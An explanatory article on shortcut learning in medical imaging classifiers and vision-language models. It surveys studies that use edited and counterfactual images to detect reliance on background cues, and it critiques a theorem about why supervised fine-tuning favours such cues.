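# Shortcut learning in medical imaging models, and counterfactual images and rewards as a remedy

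## What are shortcut learning, vision-language models and counterfactual images?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model bases its answers on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. A model that identifies diseases from medical images may come to depend on the organ in view, an instrument or the look of a particular scanner's images, and it can score well for a long time before anyone notices. Researchers can detect this dependence with counterfactual images, which are copies of an image that differ from it in one respect. Some groups also train models on these copies, hoping to stop the models from relying on shortcuts.

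Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Cognition Alignment for Gastrointestinal Diagnosis with Multimodal LLMs*, give an example from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a pill-sized camera that photographs the gut. The image showed a submucosal tumour, a growth beneath the lining of the gut. Google's Gemini 3 Pro missed it and gave a diagnosis that, according to the paper, was based on the capsule setting and not on the tumour's features. One image can't confirm this explanation, because a model that simply failed to make out the tumour would also have had to base its answer on something else, and could have given the same wrong diagnosis. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the image and asking the model again.

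### Shortcuts and signs of disease

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, so it can fail on other data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the decision rule that a network builds on such a cue. A background cue is a shortcut outside the lesion, such as bubbles, a skin marking or, if Zheng and colleagues are right, the capsule setting. A language prior is a tendency to answer from the wording of the question without using the image. The causal feature, by contrast, is the visible sign that the disease itself produces, which here means the appearance of the lesion.

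The word "causal" is meant literally here. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a skin lesion that a doctor photographs and then biopsies. The biopsy result is a proxy for whether cancer is present, and the cancer affects how the lesion looks, so a model that predicts the diagnosis from the photograph is predicting a cause from its effect. The camera and the clinic also affect the photograph. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, list acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts. In their chest X-ray experiments, the disease was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the correlated attribute was the patient's sex.

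A toy problem built by Geirhos and colleagues shows why an ordinary test doesn't expose a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, and a test set with the same arrangement gives full marks to all three. The network had learned position, which the researchers discovered only when they moved the shapes around and its performance fell to guessing.

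The same arithmetic applies in hospitals. Suppose a training set has 100 diseased and 100 healthy images, and hospital A supplied 80 of the diseased ones and 20 of the healthy ones. A model that labels an image "diseased" whenever it detects hospital A's scanner, and "healthy" otherwise, is right 80% of the time on the training set and on any test set with the same mix. A model that relies on the lesion may also be right 80% of the time, and then accuracy on such a test set can't distinguish the two, however many images it contains. If the mix reverses at the next site, as in the main example Müller and Berens use, the scanner model's accuracy drops to 20%, while the lesion model's can stay at 80%.

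Vision-language models can also answer correctly from language priors, without using the image. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, point out that if the image never varies, a correct answer cannot show that the model used it, because the model could have drawn the same answer from the finding named in the question. In an audit of eight systems on chest X-rays, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that one, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "Yes" whatever the image, and that a language model that received no image outscored two systems that did.

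*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested a general-purpose model on 100 questions about microscope slides. The model got 62 right with the correct slides, 62 with randomly chosen images from the same benchmark, and 48 with a plain grey square. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the difference between correct and random images runs from −12 to +13 percentage points, so the test could have missed some use of the slides. The lower score with grey squares hints that an image of roughly the right kind helps even when it is the wrong image, which would mean the model uses a background cue alongside a language prior.

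### How a vision-language model produces an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and answers in text. Zheng and colleagues built on the Qwen3-VL family, whose makers describe a common design in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). It has three parts:

- An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, lists of numbers that describe how each small region looks.
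- A connector, here a two-layer network, merges every two-by-two block of features into one "visual token", in the same format as the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model works with.
- A language model receives the visual tokens together with the question and writes the answer one token at a time, each time computing a probability for every token it could write next.

The language model is trained extensively on text before joint training begins. In Qwen3-VL, the first stage of joint training adjusts only the connector, using about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material. All three parts are trained together only after that. The language model has therefore learned associations between the names of organs, findings and diseases before it receives any visual tokens, and a language prior draws on those associations. The design does not force the answer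 to depend on the visual tokens.

Some developers build VLMs with an image encoder made for medicine, such as MedSigLIP in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). This should help with lesions that a general encoder represents poorly, but it can't fully solve the problem. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) cites evidence that VLMs classify images considerably worse than their own encoders do, which suggests that the encoders capture usable information that then has too little influence on the answer.

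### Fine-tuning and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce given answers, token by token. Training drives down a quantity called the loss. In the version that Zheng and colleagues use, the loss for a single training example is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}\right)$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the question about it, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ in a reference answer of length $L$, and $\theta$ the trainable parameters. The full loss is the average of this over all the examples. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Where the probability came from does not enter the formula. If bubbles in the picture lift the word "erosion" to 0.9, the loss is exactly what it would have been had the erosion itself done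 so.

The term $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier part of the reference answer, which the model is given during training when it predicts the next token. If the reference describes a lobulated, protruding lesion and then concludes "polyp", the model can predict the conclusion correctly from the description alone. After training, it has to write the description itself.

Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute, so Zheng and colleagues use low-rank adapters, a technique from *LoRA* (2021). The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to a weight matrix $W$ to give $W + BA$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, this leaves 131,072 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Zheng and colleagues also freeze the image encoder and the connector, so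 their fine-tuning can change how the language model uses its visual tokens but can't make the encoder capture a texture it missed before.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying a reference text, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) applied this to mathematics problems and other tasks that a program can check, giving a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero if it is not. The equivalent in diagnosis is a correctness reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches the label.

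The usual algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of $G$ answers, the rule gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer then receives an "advantage", its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

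Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, while a clipping rule limits each update and a penalty keeps the model near a reference copy of itself. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

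Zheng and colleagues sample eight answers per question. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a group with two correct answers has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage of a correct answer is +2.65 if only one is correct and +1 if four are. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong. When all eight answers are correct, the advantages are all zero and the question contributes no reward signal.

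That last case shows why a correctness reward may not cure shortcuts. If the model bases all eight answers on the same background cue and the cue is right, they all get the same reward, so the reward does not push the model towards using the lesion. If the cue is right more often than the model's reading of the lesion, the reward pushes the model towards using the cue. Zafar and colleagues raise the same concern about patterns in the text.

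Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known version, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), uses a simple classification loss and needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers generated by the model during training.

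### What an edited image can answer

To estimate what a VLM would have answered if a lesion had been absent, researchers edit the image's pixels and call the result a counterfactual image. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) distinguishes such image counterfactuals from causal counterfactuals, which meet a stricter definition. An image counterfactual is any change to a picture that preserves its identity, such as removing a lesion. A causal counterfactual requires a model of how the relevant variables (disease, age, sex, the image) influence one another, and it takes three steps. Abduction uses the actual data to infer the unobserved influences specific to this patient. Action sets one variable, such as disease, to a new value and cuts its ties to its usual causes. Prediction then derives the consequences while holding the patient-specific influences fixed. *CF-Seg*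 (2025) gives an example of the kind of question this method is for: what would this patient's scan look like with no disease?

An erased image, in which a blur or a fill replaces the lesion, does not show what the image would have looked like if the patient had never had the lesion. If a brain tumour has pushed the neighbouring tissue aside, filling in the tumour leaves that tissue displaced. A patient who had never had the tumour would have no displacement, and quite possibly no scan. Castro and colleagues draw a similar distinction by asking whether an annotation would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. A hand-drawn outline of the tumour would, but a pathology result would not, because editing the image does not change the tissue in the laboratory. When Zheng and colleagues blur a lesion for training and relabel the image as normal, the new label can be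 true of the edited image without being a finding about the patient.

For catching shortcuts, though, the crude edit has an advantage, because erasing the tumour keeps the background in place. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe generators that follow statistical association, so that changing one variable also changes whatever tends to occur with it. If tumours and capsule images went together in the training data, such a generator might remove the capsule look along with the tumour, and either change could then explain a different answer.

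Editing an image is an intervention on the model. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) treats the classifier itself as a causal system, with pixels as the causes and the predicted class as the effect. When we change some pixels, keep the others and run the classifier again, we directly observe how that classifier responds. The paper describes this as an audit and does not require the edited image to be clinically plausible. A small change that resembles no disease but turns "healthy" into "diseased" is what the audit is meant to find. Concluding from the changed pixels that a lesion is gone, however, involves guesswork.

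Gurram and colleagues name two ways the erasure can go wrong. It may leave part of the lesion or its secondary signs, so a model that still reports the finding could be correct. To check for this, they had physicians examine a sample of the erased images. The fill may also leave traces, and a model could answer "absent" because it detects the editing. As a safeguard, they use a control edit, made with the same shape and tool but away from the lesion.

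An erased-lesion claim is an answer that reports the finding on an image from which it has been erased. A model that always answers "absent" never makes such a claim, so Gurram and colleagues rely on the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG). The ESG is the share of erased images on which the model denies the finding, minus the same share for control-edited images, and it is zero for a model that always answers "absent". Because models in clinical use are not given edited images, Gurram and colleagues also compute a natural ESG, the same kind of difference on unedited images of one patient with and without the finding.

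## What showed that medical image models read backgrounds instead of disease?

Most of the evidence for shortcuts in medical imaging is older than vision-language models and comes from image classifiers, networks that take an image and return a probability for each diagnosis. Researchers tested a classifier at a new hospital, added and removed a suspected cue, or labelled the cue by hand in the test images and scored images with and without it separately. The cues they found came from the imaging equipment, marks people had added to the skin or the image, treatment the patient had already received, and the kind of patient.

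### The hospital and its equipment

Sicker patients end up in particular hospitals and wards, which have their own machines and imaging practices, so a model can use the look of an image as a background cue for disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. Labelling probably accounts for some of the difference, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

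They trained a network on NIH and Mount Sinai images together and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The AUC on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images was also well above the network's AUC within Mount Sinai (0.805) or within NIH (0.733). This is because in about 73% of the possible pairs in the pooled data, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

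A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network sorted 6,254 of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into inpatient and emergency cases without an error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients, so even a model built for a single hospital could use the department to predict pneumonia.

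Zech and colleagues tested whether a network that can recognise the hospital also uses it to diagnose pneumonia. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were split between Mount Sinai and NIH. With an even split, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai's patients and 0.1% of NIH's had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases, but the other three uneven splits gave the same pattern. This is better evidence that the network used the hospital than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have come from other differences between Indiana's patients and the rest.

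The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the sort of dataset behind many published COVID-19 detectors. Its 408 positive X-rays came from websites and figures in scientific papers, while all the negative ones came from NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicts the label perfectly. A network trained on this dataset lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia. Performance also dropped for simpler networks. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so different labelling standards are unlikely to explain it.

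Heat maps had highlighted the left-right markers, so they then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Gurram and colleagues used control edits for the same purpose. The million-fold and 280-fold changes come from one pair of images, though, and aren't averages.

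DeGrave and colleagues also explain why testing a model at a new hospital can fail to expose a shortcut. Networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at the old ones. If such a cue is associated with the disease at both, relying on it raises the model's score at the new hospital too. A drop in score at a new hospital is therefore a warning sign, but a model that scores well there may still rely on a shortcut.

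Checking the data for particular cues has a similar limit. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. Both properties predicted the label in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. However, DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Valencian positives from one of those three datasets, and the networks they trained on Valencian data also did badly on images from elsewhere. A dataset can pass the tests for sharpness and contrast and still produce networks that do badly on other data, especially once someone adds negatives from another source.

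### Ink, rulers and covered lesions

Dermatologists mark and measure moles that worry them, so ink and rulers tend to appear in photographs of melanoma. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 130 lesions with and without violet surgical ink on the skin. Of the 107 benign moles, the network classified 17 as melanoma without the ink and 58 with it. When they cropped the images to remove the ink, the number fell to 3.

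The lesions were the same each time, so the ink is the obvious explanation for the first change. Cropping must have done more than remove the ink, because the network did better on cropped images than on the unmarked originals. It may have removed other distractions or made the lesion larger in the frame. The ink lowered the AUC only from 0.969 to 0.922, because AUC measures ranking and the ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas. But a clinic has to act on a fixed threshold, and there the ink more than tripled the false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training set.

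The direct forerunner of lesion erasure also comes from dermatology. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, hid more and more of each lesion and trained a new network at every stage, with the same covering in the training and test images. They used 2,594 images from a public archive, ISIC, and 872 from a teaching collection, the Atlas of Dermoscopy. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, later added a stage in which the average training image replaced the background as well. The AUCs were:

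| What the network could see | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Everything except the inside of the lesion | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Everything outside a black box around the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Everything outside a larger box, covering about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |
| The larger box, with an average image as background | 0.598 | 0.641 |

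With most of the picture black and no part of the lesion visible, the network still scored 0.711 on ISIC, 0.21 above chance. Completely blank images gave 0.5, as expected. Bissoto and colleagues point out that 0.711 exceeds the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had reached in an earlier study, but the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, so the comparison isn't fair. The large box also didn't hide all information about the lesion, because it followed the lesion's centre and grew when a lesion didn't fit. This may be why some signal survived even with an average background.

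Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, objected to the rectangular boxes because a lesion's shape matters for diagnosis, so they used masks that preserved it. Their network still did no better than ones trained without any clinically meaningful information, so the concern about the dataset remained.

These experiments show that the background contains enough information to predict the label, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Every network in the table was trained and tested on images covered in the same way, and those trained without the lesion could learn only from the background. To find out what an ordinary model relies on, researchers have to train it on whole images and cover the lesion only in the test, as Gurram and colleagues do with VLMs.

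It is still unclear what the networks were picking up. Bissoto, Valle and Avila inspected all 3,466 images by hand and recorded seven possible cues: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and skin patches. Each correlated only modestly with malignancy. The networks may have combined several weak cues, or the main cue may be something people can't see, such as a small difference between cameras, which the researchers think is more likely. If they are right, removing the visible artifacts will not be enough to prevent shortcut learning.

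### Treatment and patient groups

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain already in place. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes of an existing network trained on the NIH images. Many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, which made it possible to score the network separately on cases with and without a drain.

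The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on treated patients. A detector is supposed to find the untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

A model can do worse on a subgroup without using a shortcut, because the cases may be harder. The same paper describes a hip-fracture network that detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, probably because subtle fractures are harder to see. Pneumothoraces without a drain might be harder to see too. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence that the drain itself matters. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women, and in the datasets the paper examined, the sexes also differed in how often they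 had drains. In CheXpert, a large public chest X-ray collection, the difference in performance was significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced the drains (p > 0.1). This suggests that drains caused much of the difference, though some of it may have remained.

A patient's group can also be a cue. If a disease is more common in men and a network can tell a man's X-ray from a woman's, sex helps it predict the label. The usual check is to score each group separately, but an apparent gap may come from one group having a different mix of diseases. The audit in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore samples the same mix for every group. Relabelling can also find only what somebody thinks to label. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*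 (2026) makes this point about properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains, the sort of cue that Bissoto, Valle and Avila suspected.

### Newer classifiers and image generators

Pretraining on medical images has not solved the problem. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on features from BiomedCLIP, a pretrained biomedical image encoder, to separate pneumothorax from normal chest X-rays. About 98% of the training images in one class showed a medical device, compared with about 2% in the other. On a balanced test set, average accuracy was 63.9%, but accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of diagnosis and device was 35.6%, below the 50% expected by chance. Giving the rare combinations more weight in training raised the worst figure to 71.0% with the same encoder, so the features contained better evidence than the first classifier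 had used.

Their result for skin lesions looks worse but is harder to interpret. The classifier averaged 98.2% accuracy but got every image wrong in one of the groups defined by diagnosis and the presence or absence of a ruler. Fewer than 2% of the lesions in that dataset, ISIC 2020, are malignant, so a classifier that labeled every lesion benign would produce the same two numbers without using rulers as a cue.

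In *MaskMedPaint*, Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) give a cleaner example with rulers, although they selected the images to create the problem. An ordinary classifier was 93.0% accurate on test images where rulers accompanied melanoma, as in training, but only 14.6% accurate on the target set. We would expect accuracy that far below chance if the classifier relied on the ruler and the association was reversed in the target images. These studies show that recent classifiers still use a strong shortcut when the data contain one, but they don't measure how often ordinary hospital data are this skewed. Gurram and colleagues found that nine commercial VLMs still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of erased images.

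Image generators can learn the same associations. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025), Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which makes and edits images from written descriptions, on about 170,000 chest X-rays. When they changed the description to remove cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the pacemaker also disappeared, while other devices remained. The training descriptions mentioned only "support devices", never pacemakers, so the generator must have learned the link between pacemakers and cardiomegaly from the images.

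The link has a medical basis, since some patients with enlarged hearts need pacemakers and long-term pacing can itself enlarge the heart. But a pacemaker stays in place when a heart returns to normal size, and people receive them for conditions that don't show on X-rays. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate the effect with example images but don't report how often it occurs. A classifier that changes its answer after such an edit may be responding to the missing pacemaker.

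## Why does supervised fine-tuning settle on background cues?

The classifier studies show that networks use background cues, but not why a network would use these cues rather than a lesion in the same image that predicts the label at least as well. In the abstract of their paper on CogAlign, a training method for gastrointestinal diagnosis, Zheng and colleagues write that standard supervised tuning "inevitably converges to spurious background correlations", and they argue for this in Theorem 1. The argument describes a real feature of early training, but "inevitably" is too strong, as an example with two numbers per image shows.

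### The argument of Theorem 1

The theorem replaces the VLM with a much simpler model. Two sets of hidden factors produce each image, causal ones (the lesion) and spurious ones (the background). A fixed function turns them into features $\phi_c$ and $\phi_e$, and the model weights the features, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of disease:

$$f = \sigma\left(w_c^\top \phi_c + w_e^\top \phi_e\right)$$

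Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only the weights $w_c$ and $w_e$. If $Y$ is 1 for a diseased image and 0 for a healthy one, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dw_c}{dt} = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-f)\,\phi_c\right], \qquad \frac{dw_e}{dt} = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-f)\,\phi_e\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the training images.

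Both rates contain the same error, $Y-f$, so any difference between them must come from the features. Zheng and colleagues assume that the background is simpler than the lesion, and that a simpler feature has a much larger norm (roughly, its numbers are bigger). The background weights therefore grow faster at first. As they grow, the predictions improve and the error shrinks towards zero, which slows the learning of both features. Learning stalls before the lesion weights catch up. According to the theorem, the background weights end up larger than the lesion weights, and the output is more sensitive to the background.

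### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Zheng and colleagues cite *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) for the step about simple features. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Shah and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Devansh Arpit and colleagues. Researchers had mostly used it to explain why neural networks do well on new data, but Shah and colleagues showed that it can also do harm.

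In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck, and both the digit and the vehicle predicted the label. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, and swapping in random vehicles had no effect on their answers. One of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue, so the vehicles weren't too hard to learn.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features slowing down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory. Once a network classifies an image correctly using one feature, the error fades and the image contributes little to the gradient, so the network learns little from the image's other features. The paper proves that strengthening one feature lowers the network's final response to another. The proof covers very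 wide networks that behave almost linearly, with two classes and two weakly coupled features. It doesn't show which feature ends up dominant.

Shah and colleagues, however, measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs, not by the size of a norm. A simple feature needs one piece, and a complex feature needs several. They also prove that a network with one hidden layer relies on the simple feature even when that feature separates the two classes by a much smaller distance than the complex one does. The assumption about norms, on which the proof of Theorem 1 depends, therefore needs other support.

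### A worked example

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, a background feature of +3 or −3 and a lesion feature of +1 or −1. Both are positive for diseased images and negative for healthy ones. A logistic regression starts with both weights at zero.

Both features match the label in every image, and their weights share the same error. Because the background feature is three times as large as the lesion feature, every step of gradient descent changes the background weight three times as much as the lesion weight. The background weight is therefore always three times the lesion weight. On a diseased image, the background contributes 3 × 3 = 9 parts of the score and the lesion contributes 1 × 1 = 1 part, so nine tenths of the score comes from the background.

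Suppose training continues until the model gives a diseased image a 99% probability of disease, which corresponds to a score of 4.6. If we replace the lesion with healthy tissue, changing its feature from +1 to −1, the score drops to 3.7, but the probability is still 97.5%. Setting the lesion feature to zero instead gives 98.4%. Longer training makes the model more confident but leaves the ratio at 3 to 1. The model has also made no mistakes on the training set that could have corrected its reliance on the background.

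When the background never misleads, the conclusion of Theorem 1 holds in this example, but that depends on the numbers we chose. If the lesion feature were ±3 and the background ±1, the lesion would supply nine tenths of the score. One would have to measure whether bubbles or an erosion has the larger norm inside a particular image encoder.

### What changes when the background sometimes misleads

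If the background indicates the wrong label in one image out of ten, while the lesion always indicates the right one, the push on the background weight at the first step is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4, against 1 for the lesion weight. The model still learns the background first and gets the misleading images wrong.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of this form for the early stages of training in a simplified network. The network learns the spurious feature faster if that feature's strength, multiplied by $2\alpha-1$, exceeds the strength of the core feature. In our example, $\alpha$ is the share of images in which the background agrees with the label, which is 0.9. If $\alpha$ were below two thirds, the network would learn the lesion faster at first, despite the lesion's smaller norm.

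The misleading images then have more influence on the weights, because the model gets them wrong and their errors stay large while the errors on the other images shrink. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the whole dataset in each step, after about 30 steps the misleading tenth lowers the background weight as much as the other nine tenths raise it, so the weight stops growing. After about 100 steps, the lesion contributes more to the score than the background does, and the model gets every training image right.

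In the long run the background's share goes to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on logistic regression converges to the direction of the maximum-margin solution. An image's margin is its score, taken as positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. The maximum-margin solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size. Gradient descent converges to this direction because, late in training, only the images with the smallest margins still have errors large enough to affect the weights.

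In our example, the margin is $w_c + 3w_e$ for ordinary images and $w_c - 3w_e$ for misleading ones. Any nonzero background weight $w_e$ lowers one of these margins, so the best choice is to set it to zero.

This is a counterexample to Theorem 1. The background feature has the larger norm, gradient descent minimises the usual loss and the error goes to zero, yet the model ends up relying on the lesion. The proof leaves out the fact that the error on the misleading images can't go to zero while the model depends on the background. To fit those images, the model has to use another feature, and the lesion is the only other one here.

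But the correction is very slow. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed this kind of two-feature problem. For a background feature of size $B$ that is right with probability $p$, the weight approaches

$$\frac{1}{2B}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is about 0.37 in our case. The lesion weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time. After 10,000 steps the background still supplies about 15% of the score on an ordinary image, and after ten million about 8%. A model can therefore keep some dependence on the background long after it has stopped making training errors.

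Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks. They added an artificial cue to images so that it matched the label half the time, then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. The duplication made the networks rely more on the cue, even though it added no new images.

### When longer training doesn't help

Real images contain far more than two features, and the extra features can bring the shortcut back even after long training. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used almost the same example, with a background of ±10 that was right 90% of the time, and added 298 random numbers unrelated to the label to each training case. A linear model trained on 1,000 cases got all of them right. On new data in which the background was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy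 was below 40%, and it was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

The model used the background for 90% of the cases and fitted the misleading 10% through their random numbers, which are different for every case and so can identify it. This solution can need smaller weights than one based on the lesion, and when it does, the maximum-margin solution favours the shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the background feature is large enough, there are enough random features and there are few enough exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a related mechanism, in which fitting a small number of exceptions takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset without the cue.

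The same thing seems to have happened in one of Shah and colleagues' experiments. They gave small networks a simple feature that was 95% predictive, along with complex features that were 100% predictive. The networks reached at least 98% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on new data, and scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks had apparently memorised many of the exceptions, the training examples where the simple feature was wrong. Medical images contain plenty of individual detail that a model could use to memorise them, such as a fold of tissue or the exact position of a reflection. If bubbles accompany a disease in most images, a large VLM could learn to rely on the bubbles and memorise the exceptions.

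The amount of data also affects which cue a model learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of the rule and the labels. A cue that is right 90% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label. If a rule based on the lesion took 5,000 more bits to describe, it would shorten the total description only with more than about 10,700 images. If the cue were never wrong, the longer rule would save nothing, however large the dataset. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks moved between features in the order this account predicts. They also describe cases in which more data makes a model worse by letting it learn a complicated but unreliable cue.

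### What the proofs leave open for a real VLM

Theorem 1 assumes fixed features, but neural networks learn their features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) removes this assumption for a small two-layer network. In its setup, the true rule depends on a combination of two inputs, while the shortcut is linear. The paper proves that the shortcut "inevitably dominates" when it correlates with the label as strongly as possible. This result supports the word "inevitably" better than Theorem 1 does, but only under a condition that Zheng and colleagues leave out.

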